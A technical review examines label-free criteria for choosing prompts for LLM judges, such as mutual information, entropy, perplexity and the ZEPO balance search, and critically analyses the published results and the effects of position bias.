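The example with three prompts shows how such a failure happens. If the pool contains the reversed version of prompt 1 along with prompts 2 and 3, only prompt 3 gives the right verdicts. The reversed prompt assigns such high probabilities to its verdicts that it dominates the average of the logarithms. The pseudo-labels become B, A, B, A, which gives the reversed prompt a pseudo-accuracy of 100% and prompt 3 zero. Counting votes also fails, because A wins all four votes and the search returns prompt 2.

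Three prompts make a very small pool, but even in a larger pool, all the prompts would go to the same model. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar limit when one judge voted repeatedly. Extra votes averaged out the random errors but then stopped helping, because the judge made the remaining errors consistently. The evidence on voting among different judge models is separate.

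*GLaPE* (2024) adapts the vote to questions with open-ended answers, such as arithmetic problems. It measures how often a prompt yields the same answer over repeated runs, then moves that figure towards the average for all prompts that led to that answer. In its example, one prompt gives the wrong answer, 36, in 70% of runs. The average for prompts that gave 36 is 46.7%, so the prompt's score goes down.

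### Perplexity

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed a criterion that doesn't use the model's answers at all. Their hypothesis was that a model does better with a prompt whose language is familiar from its training data. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*. For a prompt with the text filled in, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

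$$\mathrm{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})\Big)^{-1/n}.$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model's prediction of each token is about as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Gonen and colleagues started with a few handwritten prompts per task and expanded them to between 94 and 178 by paraphrasing them with GPT-3, then translating the results into other languages and back. They kept the three prompts with the lowest perplexity, averaged over 1,000 texts.

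With Meta's OPT 175B, the Spearman correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81 on AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story. Lower perplexity tended to go with higher accuracy, which supports the hypothesis. On film reviews and offensive tweets, however, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.23, contrary to the hypothesis.

The three selected prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with another model, Bloom. Most of that came from one dataset of news headlines, where both models gained about 10 points. Without that dataset, the average gains are about 0.4 and 1.0 points. With Bloom on AG News, the three selected prompts were 12.5 points less accurate than the handwritten ones, even though the correlation over all prompts was −0.44, in the direction Gonen and colleagues had hoped for.

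Later tests have been discouraging. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found weak or no correlation between perplexity and performance in about 45% of cases with Llama models. *FamiCom* (2024) found that the relationship is no longer obvious on tasks that need more reasoning steps. Comparing two summaries against a long article is arguably such a task.

### Most of these scores are parts of mutual information

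The papers that introduced these methods used different datasets, prompts and models, so their published gains are not comparable. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) puts the methods into one framework and tests them side by side.

In their framework, global entropy is the first term of mutual information, except that it treats each answer as certain before averaging. Local entropy is the second term. Lu and colleagues maximised it, but maximising mutual information means keeping it low. Another method, minimum description length, picks the prompt that gives the most confident answer for each text, which amounts to minimising the second term one text at a time.

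Yang and colleagues also link the vote over prompts to the second term, but that link is looser. They approximate the vote by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_y p_I(y \mid x_i)\log \bar{p}(y \mid x_i),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average over all prompts. This expression equals minus the local entropy, *minus* the average divergence between the prompt's answers and the average answers. The divergence is where the other prompts come in, and mutual information has nothing like it. That is why a vote can expose a reversed prompt if most of the others are right, while mutual information never can. Perplexity fits the framework least well, because it depends on the probability of the prompt and not of the answers.

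Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each, using ten models of 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. They scored each method by the F1 of the prompt it selected, as a percentage of the F1 of the best prompt. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. They report detailed results for one model, OPT 2.7B, and found a similar pattern with the others.

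No method was best in every case. Global entropy had the best average of the existing methods, at 87.79% of the best prompt's F1. It did well on datasets with balanced labels and poorly on unbalanced ones, where mutual information was best. Perplexity and local entropy did worse than the average prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that perplexity may have done poorly because their prompts could place the text anywhere, while Gonen and colleagues always put it first.

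A combination of global entropy and minimum description length reached 94.98%. But this method can use a different prompt for every text, so it doesn't produce a single prompt that someone could read and reuse. Its results were also unstable when Yang and colleagues reran the selection on random halves of the prompts. They also developed and tested the combinations on the same 13 datasets, which probably inflates the best combination's score slightly.

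They did better still by correcting the probabilities. Their correction divides the probability of each answer by that answer's average over all the texts:

$$\tilde{q}_I(y \mid x) = \frac{p_I(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_I(y \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose a judge gives A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 on four pairs, and so answers A every time. The averages are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. After dividing each answer's probability by its average, A still wins the first pair, by 1.2 to 0.4, but B wins the second, by 1.6 to 0.8. The corrected verdicts are A, B, A, B, with no change to the prompt. With this correction, the single prompt selected by mutual information reached 96.85% of the best corrected prompt's F1. Anyone who has the probabilities can therefore remove a judge's bias towards one answer directly, and may not need to search for a prompt without it.

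A high percentage of the best prompt's score can look impressive even when there was little to gain. On the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues had human ratings, keeping the original judge prompt would have achieved at least 95% of the best wording's correlation with those ratings. Sorensen and colleagues use a more informative scale, on which the average prompt counts as zero.

### What carries over to judging

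The most worrying difference is that Yang and colleagues left out datasets on which every prompt did worse than a random baseline, and datasets on which always giving the most common label would have scored well. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it removes the cases in which the criteria are most likely to fail. Somebody tuning a judge without labels can't apply the same filter, because they don't know whether any of their prompts beats guessing.

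Global entropy works less well when labels are unbalanced, but this matters less for pairwise judging, because randomizing the order of the responses keeps the right answers roughly balanced, as Zhou and colleagues' criterion assumes. Pointwise scores can be unbalanced even when they are correct. On SummEval, for example, people gave most summaries the top score for factual consistency, so a judge that agreed with them would have a low global entropy.

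A judge can also be confident, balanced and responsive to the texts while judging the wrong quality. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer summary, however the prompt describes coherence. If the summaries are shown in random order, its verdicts split evenly between first and second, and if it is sure of each verdict, its mutual information is close to the maximum of 1 bit. A classifier of film reviews has less scope for this mistake, because sentiment is usually a review's most obvious feature. With two competent summaries, length may well be easier to detect than coherence.

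Judges do sometimes come close to completely reversing the correct scores, and such a judge could still have high mutual information. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) had language models judge real and deliberately flawed texts. Without access to the papers under review, the judge gave real peer reviews an average score of 0.383, and reviews that misrepresented the papers' methods 0.913. On news summaries, human-written references scored 0.234 even when the judge could see the article, while summaries with invented conspiracy theories scored 0.703. Human references are not always good summaries, but it is hard to argue that fabricated ones are better.

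Mutual information can also be impractical to calculate, because it requires the probabilities of the answers and some companies don't provide them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual calculation for a yes/no judge, which adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no". The commercial service it used returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which should normally be enough for a choice between A and B.

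If a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the verdict is often nearly certain by the time the model reaches it. The second term of mutual information is then close to zero, so the score reduces to global entropy. One could instead estimate the probabilities by running each comparison many times, but that multiplies the computation the search requires.

The probabilities a judge assigns to possible verdicts do seem useful for judging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking a judge's most likely verdict with averaging the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With averaging, judges that gave a verdict immediately also beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. These results show that probabilities can improve verdicts under a given prompt, but not that they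 can identify the best prompt.

### Newer models, related problems

OPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are out of date, and the original GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions. Sorensen and colleagues' calibration argument may therefore not apply to the chat models now used as judges. The best recent evidence comes from work on a related problem, how to get correct labels from a model without supplying any.

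*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for the set of labels that makes each label easiest for the model to predict from all the others. As with confidence, some degenerate sets of labels also score well, so the method adds a penalty for logical contradictions. A pairwise judge would contradict itself, for example, if it preferred each of two texts to the other.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) then tested methods of this type under harder conditions. Some datasets had unbalanced labels, and in others the texts had a conspicuous feature unrelated to the right answer, such as their political leaning or sentiment. Every existing method it tested did significantly worse on these datasets than on ones without these problems. The paper also tried combining several label-free predictors, since at least one of them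 might track the intended quality. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

In automated machine learning, *AgentSSL* (2026) similarly notes that statistics of a model's predictions can replace labelled data when choosing between models, but that they rely on assumptions that may not hold across datasets or models. For a judge, the crucial assumption is that whatever makes its answers confident and varied is also what people care about.

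## How does the search for balanced verdicts work, and what did it achieve?

Global entropy did best among the older criteria that Yang and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues use almost the same criterion in ZEPO (Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization), a search method for judge prompts. It repeatedly rewords the judge's instruction and keeps the wording under which the judge picks the first and the second text about equally often. On two small models, ZEPO raised agreement with people for almost every quality tested. But the starting instructions were poor, and for one of the models a different handwritten instruction did about as well without any search.

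### The observation behind the method

Zhou and colleagues began by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase a judge's instruction and giving the different versions to Llama-3 8B. For each version they measured agreement with human ratings. They also measured the *decision rate* for A, the share of comparisons in which the judge gave A a higher probability than B:

$$p_{I,A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p_I(A \mid x_i) > p_I(B \mid x_i)\big].$$

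Agreement varied widely between the paraphrases and was closely related to the decision rate. A plot of agreement against decision rate forms an upside-down U that peaks near a decision rate of 0.5. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the points and describe the fit as nearly perfect. They hypothesized that rewording affects agreement mainly by changing how strongly the judge favours one letter.

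Arithmetic explains part of this curve. If people choose A on half the pairs and the judge chooses A on 92% of them, the two must disagree on at least 42% of the pairs, so accuracy can't exceed 58%. A very unbalanced judge must therefore agree poorly with people, but balance alone doesn't guarantee good agreement. ZEPO depends on the empirical finding that balanced prompts did agree better with people when the judge was Llama-3 8B.

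### The objective

For a judge with $J$ possible answers, ZEPO scores a prompt by the average distance of its decision rates from an even split, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

$$C_{\mathrm{bal}}(I) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big|\frac{1}{J} - p_{I,j}\Big|.$$

Zhou and colleagues call this fairness, though *balance* is a plainer name. In pairwise judging there are two answers and the two distances are equal, so the formula reduces to $-|p_{I,A} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The score is 0 for an even split and −0.5 if the judge gives the same letter every time. A judge that picks one letter 70% of the time scores −0.2, whichever letter it is.

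An even split is the right target only if people choose each position about half the time, and they seem to. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a large set of chatbot responses in random order.

With two answers, balance ranks prompts in the same order as global entropy, the entropy of the verdicts a prompt produces. If $p$ is the decision rate for A, the entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, and its slope, $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, is positive below one half and negative above it. Entropy therefore falls as $p$ moves away from one half in either direction, as balance does. Decision rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85 give balances of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.35, and entropies of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.61 bits. A search that picks the highest value will return the same prompt with either measure.

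When there are three possible answers (A, B or a tie), balance and entropy can rank prompts differently. Suppose one prompt yields 50% A, 50% B and no ties, and another yields 68% A, 16% B and 16% ties. The first has the better balance, −0.222 against −0.231, but the second has the higher entropy, 1.22 bits against 1. Neither criterion is well justified with three answers, because both favor an even three-way split and there is no reason to expect people to call a third of the pairs a tie.

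Lu and colleagues had already used this criterion to order worked examples, and ZEPO applies it to judges' instructions.

On *zepo*, their code page, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) suggest that optimising balance could ideally reduce several biases at once, including the preference for longer texts. This seems wrong for length, because a judge that always picks the longer text is already balanced.

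### The search

ZEPO is a greedy search, meaning that it always moves to whichever option looks best at the time:

1. Make the handwritten seed prompt the current prompt.
2. Ask GPT-3.5-turbo for five paraphrases of the current prompt.
3. Run the judge on the unlabelled pairs under each paraphrase and compute the balance.
4. Make the most balanced paraphrase the current prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until five rounds are complete, then return the current prompt.

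Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for paraphrases, telling it to "be diverse and creative" and to return only the instruction. They set the temperature to 0.9 so that the paraphrases would vary. From the second round on, the model paraphrased a paraphrase, so the final prompt could be up to five rewordings away from the seed.

As printed, the update rule in step 4 compares the five new paraphrases only with each other, not with the current prompt, so the search can replace the current prompt with a less balanced one. If round 3 finds a prompt with a balance of −0.01 and the best paraphrase in round 4 scores −0.06, the search still moves to that paraphrase.

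The rule also affects how much the method effectively searches. If a paraphrase's balance were unrelated to that of the prompt it came from, the first four rounds would be wasted, and the result would just be the best of the last five paraphrases. If distances from an even split were spread uniformly between 0 and 0.4, the best of five would average 0.067 and the best of 25 would average 0.015.

The five final scores in the paper are all within 0.018 of an even split, which is closer than one would expect from the best of five. Perhaps paraphrases tend to be about as balanced as the prompt they came from, or most of them were fairly balanced anyway. The program may also keep the best prompt it has found, regardless of the printed rule. Any reimplementation of ZEPO should certainly do this, since it takes no extra computation.

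### A seed prompt and its rewording

The most unbalanced of the published seeds was the one for fluency. Its score of −0.417 means that the judge gave the same letter in about 92% of comparisons. These are the main parts of the seed and of the wording that the search selected:

| Part | Seed | Selected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Evaluate and compare the fluency of the two summary candidates" | "Evaluate the smoothness of each summary choice" |
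| Question | "Which summary candidate has better fluency?" | "Decide which summary showcases better fluency" |
| Letters | "If the candidate A is better, please return 'A'" (then the same for B) | "Choose 'A' for candidate A or 'B' for candidate B" |
| Format | "You must return the choice only" | "Please only submit your chosen option" |

With the selected wording, the balance was −0.018, so the judge gave its more frequent letter only about 52% of the time. The two instructions are nearly the same to a human reader. Neither explains what fluency is, except that the second uses the word "smoothness".

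It isn't clear which of the changes mattered, but it may have been the change to the line about the letters. The seed has one sentence for A and another for B, while the selected wording offers both letters in a single sentence. All five published rewordings make that change. If it is responsible, the search mostly repaired the answer format and did little to improve the judge's understanding of fluency or coherence. But GPT-3.5 may have merged the two sentences in nearly all its paraphrases, including those the search rejected. Changing only that line of the seed would be an easy test.

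Some rewordings also lose part of the definition. Under the seed instruction for consistency, a summary is inconsistent if it adds errors, contradictions or distortions of the article. The selected instruction is to note "any mistakes or differences in the summaries", which could mean differences from the article or between the two summaries. The search for balance does not penalize this kind of vagueness.

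### The cost of a search

Five rounds of five paraphrases make 25 candidate prompts. On SummEval, Zhou and colleagues used 2,400 comparisons for each candidate, so tuning the instruction for one quality takes 25 × 2,400 = 60,000 calls to the judge, and tuning for all four SummEval qualities takes 240,000. The other two datasets needed fewer comparisons per candidate, with 840 for News Room, another set of news summaries (21,000 in all), and 1,200 for the dialogue dataset TopicalChat (30,000 in all).

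This is a lot compared with the evaluation itself. SummEval has 100 articles with 16 summaries each. Liu and colleagues base their ranking method on merge sort, which needs at most 49 comparisons to rank 16 items, so ranking the summaries of all 100 articles takes at most 4,900. Tuning the prompt therefore takes at least 12 times as much computation as using it once. That could still be worthwhile for a judge that will run for months, and calls to a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters are cheap.

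Most of these calls are probably unnecessary. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a decision rate near one half is 0.05. The published seeds had decision rates that differed from one half by 0.217 to 0.417, which is at least four standard errors, so 100 comparisons would have been enough to reject any of them. Zhou and colleagues leave more efficient versions to future work.

### Which final scores differ from zero?

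The standard error matters even more at the end of the search, when the candidates are all close to an even split. For $N$ independent comparisons and a decision rate near one half, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{N}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is 0.010 for 2,400 comparisons and 0.017 for 840. An observed score is clearly different from zero if it is about two standard errors away, or 0.020 on SummEval and 0.034 on News Room.

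| Quality | Seed | Selected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.288 | −0.007 |
| Fluency | −0.417 | −0.018 |
| Consistency | −0.295 | −0.012 |
| Relevance | −0.3625 | −0.0003 |
| Informativeness | −0.217 | −0.001 |

All five seeds are clearly unbalanced. By this standard, none of the selected wordings can be distinguished from a perfectly balanced one. Their scores also don't differ reliably from each other, so we can't conclude that the relevance prompt (−0.0003) is better balanced than the coherence prompt (−0.007).

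The scores closest to zero are better than a perfectly balanced prompt would usually produce. If a prompt's true decision rate were exactly 0.5, chance would still move the observed rate by an average of 0.8 standard errors, giving a typical score of −0.008 with 2,400 comparisons. One verdict in 2,400 changes the rate by 0.0004, which is more than the whole of a −0.0003 score, so in that case the number of comparisons must have been slightly different or the researchers averaged several results. A search that picks the best of many noisy scores tends to find prompts that scored well by chance on that sample, and their balance would probably be a little worse on new texts.

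The true standard errors may be larger because many comparisons share a source article, with 240 per article on SummEval and 42 on News Room. With $m$ comparisons per article and a correlation of $c$ between any two verdicts on the same article, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)c}$. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 0.019 on SummEval and 0.020 on News Room. Using more articles with fewer pairs from each would give a better estimate for the same number of calls.

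Sixteen summaries can form exactly 240 ordered pairs, and the seven summaries per article in News Room can form 42, so the judge probably compared every pair in both orders, which could make the errors smaller. If the judge picks the same summary both times, the pair contributes one A and one B and adds no error. If a share $q$ of the 1,200 SummEval pairs get the same letter twice instead, the standard error is about $0.5\sqrt{q/1200}$. This is 0.010 when $q$ is one half, as before, but 0.006 when $q$ is 0.2. With the smaller error, the fluency score of −0.018 could be a real imbalance, though too small to matter much.

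The search can reliably separate bad prompts from balanced ones but can't rank the balanced ones, so it might as well stop once a candidate is within two or three hundredths of an even split.

### Results

Zhou and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with human ratings by ranking the texts from its pairwise verdicts and computing the Spearman correlation between the ranking and the ratings. The table gives the correlation under the seed prompt, then under the prompt that ZEPO selected.

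| Dataset and quality | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| News Room: coherence | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.57 |
| News Room: relevance | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| News Room: informativeness | 0.19 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| News Room: fluency | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.45 → 0.56 |
| SummEval: coherence | 0.06 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.25 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.07 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
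| SummEval: relevance | 0.16 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.39 |
| TopicalChat: naturalness | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.16 |
| TopicalChat: engagement | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| TopicalChat: overall quality | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.46 |

The correlation rose in 20 of the 22 cases, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The average over the two summarisation datasets rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. On TopicalChat, it rose from 0.18 to 0.23 for Mistral. The paper reports a rise from 0.05 to 0.30 for Llama-3, but the three seed results in its table average 0.08, so the gain is about 0.21 rather than 0.25.

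The paper reports these gains as percentages, such as 17% for Mistral and 10% for Llama-3 on summarisation, but they are absolute differences in correlation. Mistral's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.35, roughly doubling, while Llama-3's rose by 28% in relative terms.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but Liu and colleagues provide a rough estimate of the noise. They ranked the summaries ten times with Mistral 7B, changing only the random seed of the ranking procedure. The correlation for coherence had a standard deviation of 0.016 on News Room and 0.009 on SummEval. Mistral's fall of 0.02 for relevance could easily be noise, and so could Llama-3's rise of 0.03. Most of the other gains are far too large to be noise.

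### How much of the gain came from poor seeds?

The gains are large partly because the seed prompts performed so poorly. With its seed prompt, Mistral had a correlation of 0.01 for fluency on SummEval, so it was effectively ranking the summaries at random.

Liu and colleagues, who include most of the ZEPO researchers, had tested the same version of Mistral 7B on the same eight combinations of dataset and quality. Their handwritten instructions were shorter. The one for coherence asks the judge to compare the coherence of two summaries, shows the summaries, and then asks which is more coherent. It doesn't define coherence.

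| Instruction for Mistral 7B | News Room | SummEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEPO's seed | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ZEPO's selected wording | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Shorter handwritten instruction | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The last row uses the simpler of the two ranking methods that Liu and colleagues tested. The average with the other method was 0.39. The two papers report identical results for direct scoring, so they evidently measured agreement in the same way. They may have differed in other respects, such as the settings of the ranking procedure. The shorter instruction also has one part before the summaries and another after them. Even so, switching from one handwritten instruction to another gained at least as much as the search.

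The search could still help someone without labels, who might otherwise write the bad instruction and never find out. A decision rate of 92% would be an obvious warning. But seeing that warning takes only a few hundred comparisons, and writing two or three other instructions by hand might then be enough to fix the problem.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that ZEPO outperformed direct scoring on average, but the advantage comes from News Room. On SummEval, Llama-3's average correlation was 0.34 under both methods. Mistral's was 0.25 under direct scoring, 0.27 under a version that takes a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, and 0.26 under ZEPO. Direct scoring needs no search and just 1,600 calls per quality to score all the summaries. However, it used prompts that earlier work had already calibrated, an advantage the ZEPO seeds lacked.

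The results are harder to interpret because the paper compares the selected prompt with the seed but not with an average paraphrase. If most paraphrases were better than the seed, picking one at random would also have produced a gain, and only the rest of the improvement would be due to balance. The relationship between balance and agreement across paraphrases suggests that balance helped, but the results table can't show by how much.

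### Balance against other criteria

Zhou and colleagues compared balance with three other label-free criteria by computing how strongly each one correlates with human agreement across prompts. This is a direct test of proxy validity. The other criteria were:

- *confidence*, which is local entropy with the sign reversed;
- *context-free confidence*, the same calculation with "N/A" in place of the texts, which shows whether the instruction alone makes the judge favour a letter;
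- *calibration*, which is $-\big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\log p_I(A \mid x_i) - \log p_I(B \mid x_i))\big|$ and is highest when the judge's preferences for A and B cancel out on a logarithmic scale.

Balance had the strongest Spearman correlation with agreement, followed by calibration. The two confidence measures did too poorly to be useful objectives.

Calibration and balance can rank prompts very differently. Suppose a judge compares four pairs. Under one prompt, its probabilities for A are 0.99, 0.99, 0.4 and 0.4. The verdicts are A, A, B and B, so balance is perfect, but the two confident answers give a calibration score of −2.1. Under another prompt, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.23. The calibration score is almost exactly zero because the one fairly confident B offsets three hesitant As, but the balance score is −0.25. Balance may have done better because agreement with people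 depends only on which answer the judge picks in each comparison.

The comparison is less favourable to ZEPO than it looks because it leaves out global entropy, which would have tied exactly with balance. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues for using confidence to choose examples, but Lu and colleagues got their best results with global entropy. The comparison also leaves out mutual information and the vote over prompts.

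A strong correlation across all the prompts could also come mostly from the very unbalanced ones, whose verdicts are bound to agree poorly with people's. The search ends among prompts whose verdicts are all close to evenly split. Differences in balance among these prompts are mostly noise, so they are unlikely to predict which prompt's verdicts agree best with people's.

### No search with labels to compare it with

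The researchers could easily have measured how much agreement ZEPO missed. They had human ratings for all three datasets, so they could have used them to find the best of the 25 candidates and compared it with the most balanced one. Without that comparison, the gain of 0.17 for Mistral could be nearly everything that rewording can achieve or only half of it.

Searches that use labels have since appeared, though none fills this gap. In *HPSS*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B on four tasks, including SummEval and TopicalChat. They used half of each dataset, with its human ratings, to choose the prompt and the other half to test it. Their prompts improved on a widely used one by an average of 29.4%, this time in relative terms. But the judges scored single texts, and the search could change eight parts of the prompt, such as the scoring scale and the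 number of examples. These are bigger changes than a paraphrase, so the result is little guide to how close wording chosen for balance comes to the best available.

Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, used human labels to tune a GPT-4o judge on business tasks at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. Optimising only the instruction improved agreement by an average of 27% over the original prompt, while choosing good worked examples improved it by 56%. Rewording did not always help, even with labels. When the judge rated answers from an in-house system for helpfulness and formatting, one optimiser's instructions gave the same correlations as the original, 0.184 and 0.394. Jang and Silavong compared their method with several others, but not with ZEPO.

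### Would it work on stronger judges?

ZEPO was tested on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, which were small models even in 2024, and there appears to be no published replication on anything stronger. Zhen and colleagues tuned judge prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models on SummEval, but they asked people for labels in every round.

Newer judges still have a position bias that ZEPO could correct. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* all favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60% of the time. But that is a balance of only about −0.1, compared with −0.2 to −0.4 for ZEPO's seeds. Picking the second response 60% of the time limits accuracy to 90%, and all three judges agreed with people only about 70% of the time. Most of their disagreements with people must therefore have another cause, so a search for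 balance would probably improve these judges much less than it improved Mistral.

Rewording may affect some newer judges less than it appears to. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of wording, text order and random variation between runs. Removing the random variation eliminated about four-fifths of the apparent effect of wording for Qwen3.6-27B, but only about 8% for Gemma 3 27B. The order of the texts was the largest source of disagreement for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so seeking balanced verdicts at least addresses the right problem for these two judges.

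When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Qwen's verdicts became far more repeatable, but the effect of wording grew nearly fivefold. ZEPO counts whichever letter is more likely, which amounts to using a temperature of 0, so a search could still change Qwen's verdicts considerably. No one has tested whether the most balanced wordings would produce the verdicts that agree best with people's.

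Temperature can also change the balance score. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.6 on every pair. Under ZEPO's rule its verdict is always A, which gives the worst possible balance, −0.5. If its answers are sampled with those probabilities instead, 60% are A and the balance is −0.1. Its verdicts don't depend on the texts in either case, but the second score is five times closer to zero. For judges that don't expose their probabilities, a search should therefore use the same temperature for every candidate, preferably close to zero.

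## What does balance detect, and does swapping the order do the same job?

Balance detects a preference for a position or an answer letter, and very little else. Searching for balance relies on the assumption that a judge is better if its verdicts split evenly between the first text and the second, but a useless judge's verdicts can split evenly too. Showing each pair in both orders corrects the preference directly, and it did better than ZEPO where Zhou and colleagues compared the two.

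### Any judge that ignores the order is balanced

Suppose a judge picks summary X over summary Y in either order. If a coin toss decides which summary comes first, X is first half the time, so the judge answers A half the time. The same is true of every other pair, so the expected decision rate is one half, whatever the reasons for the judge's preferences.

All of these judges therefore have perfect balance, apart from sampling error:

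- one that always picks the text people prefer;
- one that always picks the longer text;
- one that always picks the text people like less;
- one that tosses a coin.

The first agrees with people on every pair and the third on none.

Balance can't detect a judge's preference for longer or shorter texts, and real judges have shown both. *The Comparative Trap*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues, found that language models favour long-winded and authoritative texts, and do so more when they compare two texts than when they score one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in the cheap ones but none in the most capable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), found the opposite preference in five newer models, which all tended to judge against the better answer when it contained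 padding.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, such as sad or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The better answer came first in half the items, so an aversion to emotional writing would not by itself have changed the decision rate. A judge's accuracy can therefore fall below chance while its balance stays the same.

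Balance also cannot detect self-preference, a judge's preference for its own writing, unless the judge's own texts appear in one position more often than the other. Zhou and colleagues listed self-preference among the biases that balance could reduce.

### When restoring balance helps

Signal detection theory gives a simple model of how position bias affects accuracy. Psychologists use it to separate how well someone detects a stimulus from a habit of favouring one answer, as *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) explains. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models.

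Suppose people prefer one text in every pair. The judge receives a signal of strength $m$ in favour of that text, plus random noise with a standard normal distribution. It then adds a shift $c$ in favour of whichever text comes first, and picks the text that comes out ahead. If people's choice is first, the judge agrees with them with probability $\Phi(m+c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's choice is second, the probability is $\Phi(m-c)$. In random order, the judge's accuracy $A$ and its rate $p$ of choosing the first text are

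$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(m+c) + \Phi(m-c)\big], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(m+c) + 1 - \Phi(m-c)\big].$$

When $c$ is small, $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is about $c\,\varphi(m)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, and accuracy is about $\Phi(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}m\,\varphi(m)\,c^2$. Combining the two gives

$$A \approx \Phi(m) - \frac{m\,(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}{2\varphi(m)}.$$

This is a parabola that peaks at a decision rate of one half, like the curve Zhou and colleagues found for Llama-3 8B. They measured agreement by rank correlation rather than accuracy, but rank correlation should peak in the same place.

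The table shows exact values for a fairly good judge ($m = 1$) and for one that tends to prefer the wrong text ($m = -1$).

| Shift $c$ | Decision rate for A | Accuracy if $m = 1$ | Accuracy if $m = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The decision rate in the last row is about as uneven as that of ZEPO's seed prompt for fluency. Removing a shift of that size raises the good judge's accuracy from 58% to 84%. Most of the benefit comes from correcting severe imbalance, since going from a decision rate of 0.6 to an even split gains only about two percentage points.

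The gain from balancing also depends on how good the judge is. With $m = 0.2$, a judge that picks the first text 74% of the time loses only 1.5 points to position bias, because its accuracy would be just 58% even without the bias. With $m = 0$, the judge does no better than chance, and balancing does not help. When $m$ is negative, the parabola turns upside down, so a search for balance picks the worst prompt available.

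Under this model, ZEPO depends on the assumption that paraphrasing an instruction changes $c$ but not $m$. Suppose one wording has $m = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, and another has $m = 0.5$ and $c = 0$. The first has a decision rate of 0.62 and an accuracy of 81%. The search would choose the second because it is perfectly balanced, even though its accuracy is only 69%.

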